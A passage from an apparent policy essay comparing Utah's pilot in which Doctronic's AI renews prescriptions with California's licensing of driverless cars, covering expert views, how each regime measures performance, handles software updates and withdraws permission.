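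Other experts are more favorable. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, sees the staged reviews and automatic referrals as meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She also stresses the problem the pilot is meant to solve, which is that many rural Utahns have no doctor nearby, and people who can't renew a prescription may stop taking the medicine. A fair comparison therefore has to include patients who would otherwise get no renewal.

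The critics' case against the drug list is stronger than their case against the pilot as a whole. Physicians approve every renewal in the first phase, so suspending the pilot then would have protected few patients and stopped the state from learning anything. Moving a blood thinner to the second phase on the basis of 250 mixed cases would be much harder to defend. Utah involved members of the licensing board in planning the acne pilot.

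### How the two fields compare

| | Driverless cars in California | Prescribing AI in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants authority | The DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for robotaxi services | The Office of AI Policy, by contract and in consultation with the licensing division |
| What they count | Test miles, then crashes and other incidents | Patients, agreement with physicians, adverse events |
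| After an update | The company keeps its miles | Doctronic keeps its patient count |
| Expansion | The DMV approves new areas | A change to the contract |
| Withdrawal | Limits on the fleet, or suspension | The office can end Doctronic's contract at any time, and each contract runs for 12 months |

California's evidence is better because it measures harm and compares it with the harm that human drivers cause. Utah mostly measures how often the AI agrees with physicians, who can be wrong. Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and the physician gave the same main diagnosis 81% of the time. When they differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's performance in 36% of the cases they examined. Measuring agreement therefore penalizes an AI for some correct answers and rewards it for repeating a physician's mistakes. Utah could have a second group of physicians judge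 the disputed cases without knowing which answer came from the AI.

Neither field deals well with updates. Doctronic promises in its proposal, which is part of its contract, to feed clinical results back into the AI's training, but the contract doesn't require the count of 250 patients to restart when the AI changes. The physicians could therefore approve the work of one version and then let a different one prescribe alone. A short return to advance approval after each major update would take little time, since 100 renewals take a physician a few days at most.

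Utah's permissions expire automatically, like the increases in the shop's rule. Doctronic's lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it by at most another 12. California, by contrast, had to justify suspending Cruise's permits, and it did so only after someone was seriously injured.

Utah may still find it hard to withdraw an AI's permission once patients depend on it, as the shop would if it had laid off its clerks. A patient in a county without a doctor may have no other way to renew a prescription, whereas San Francisco still had taxis and buses when Cruise's cars stopped running.
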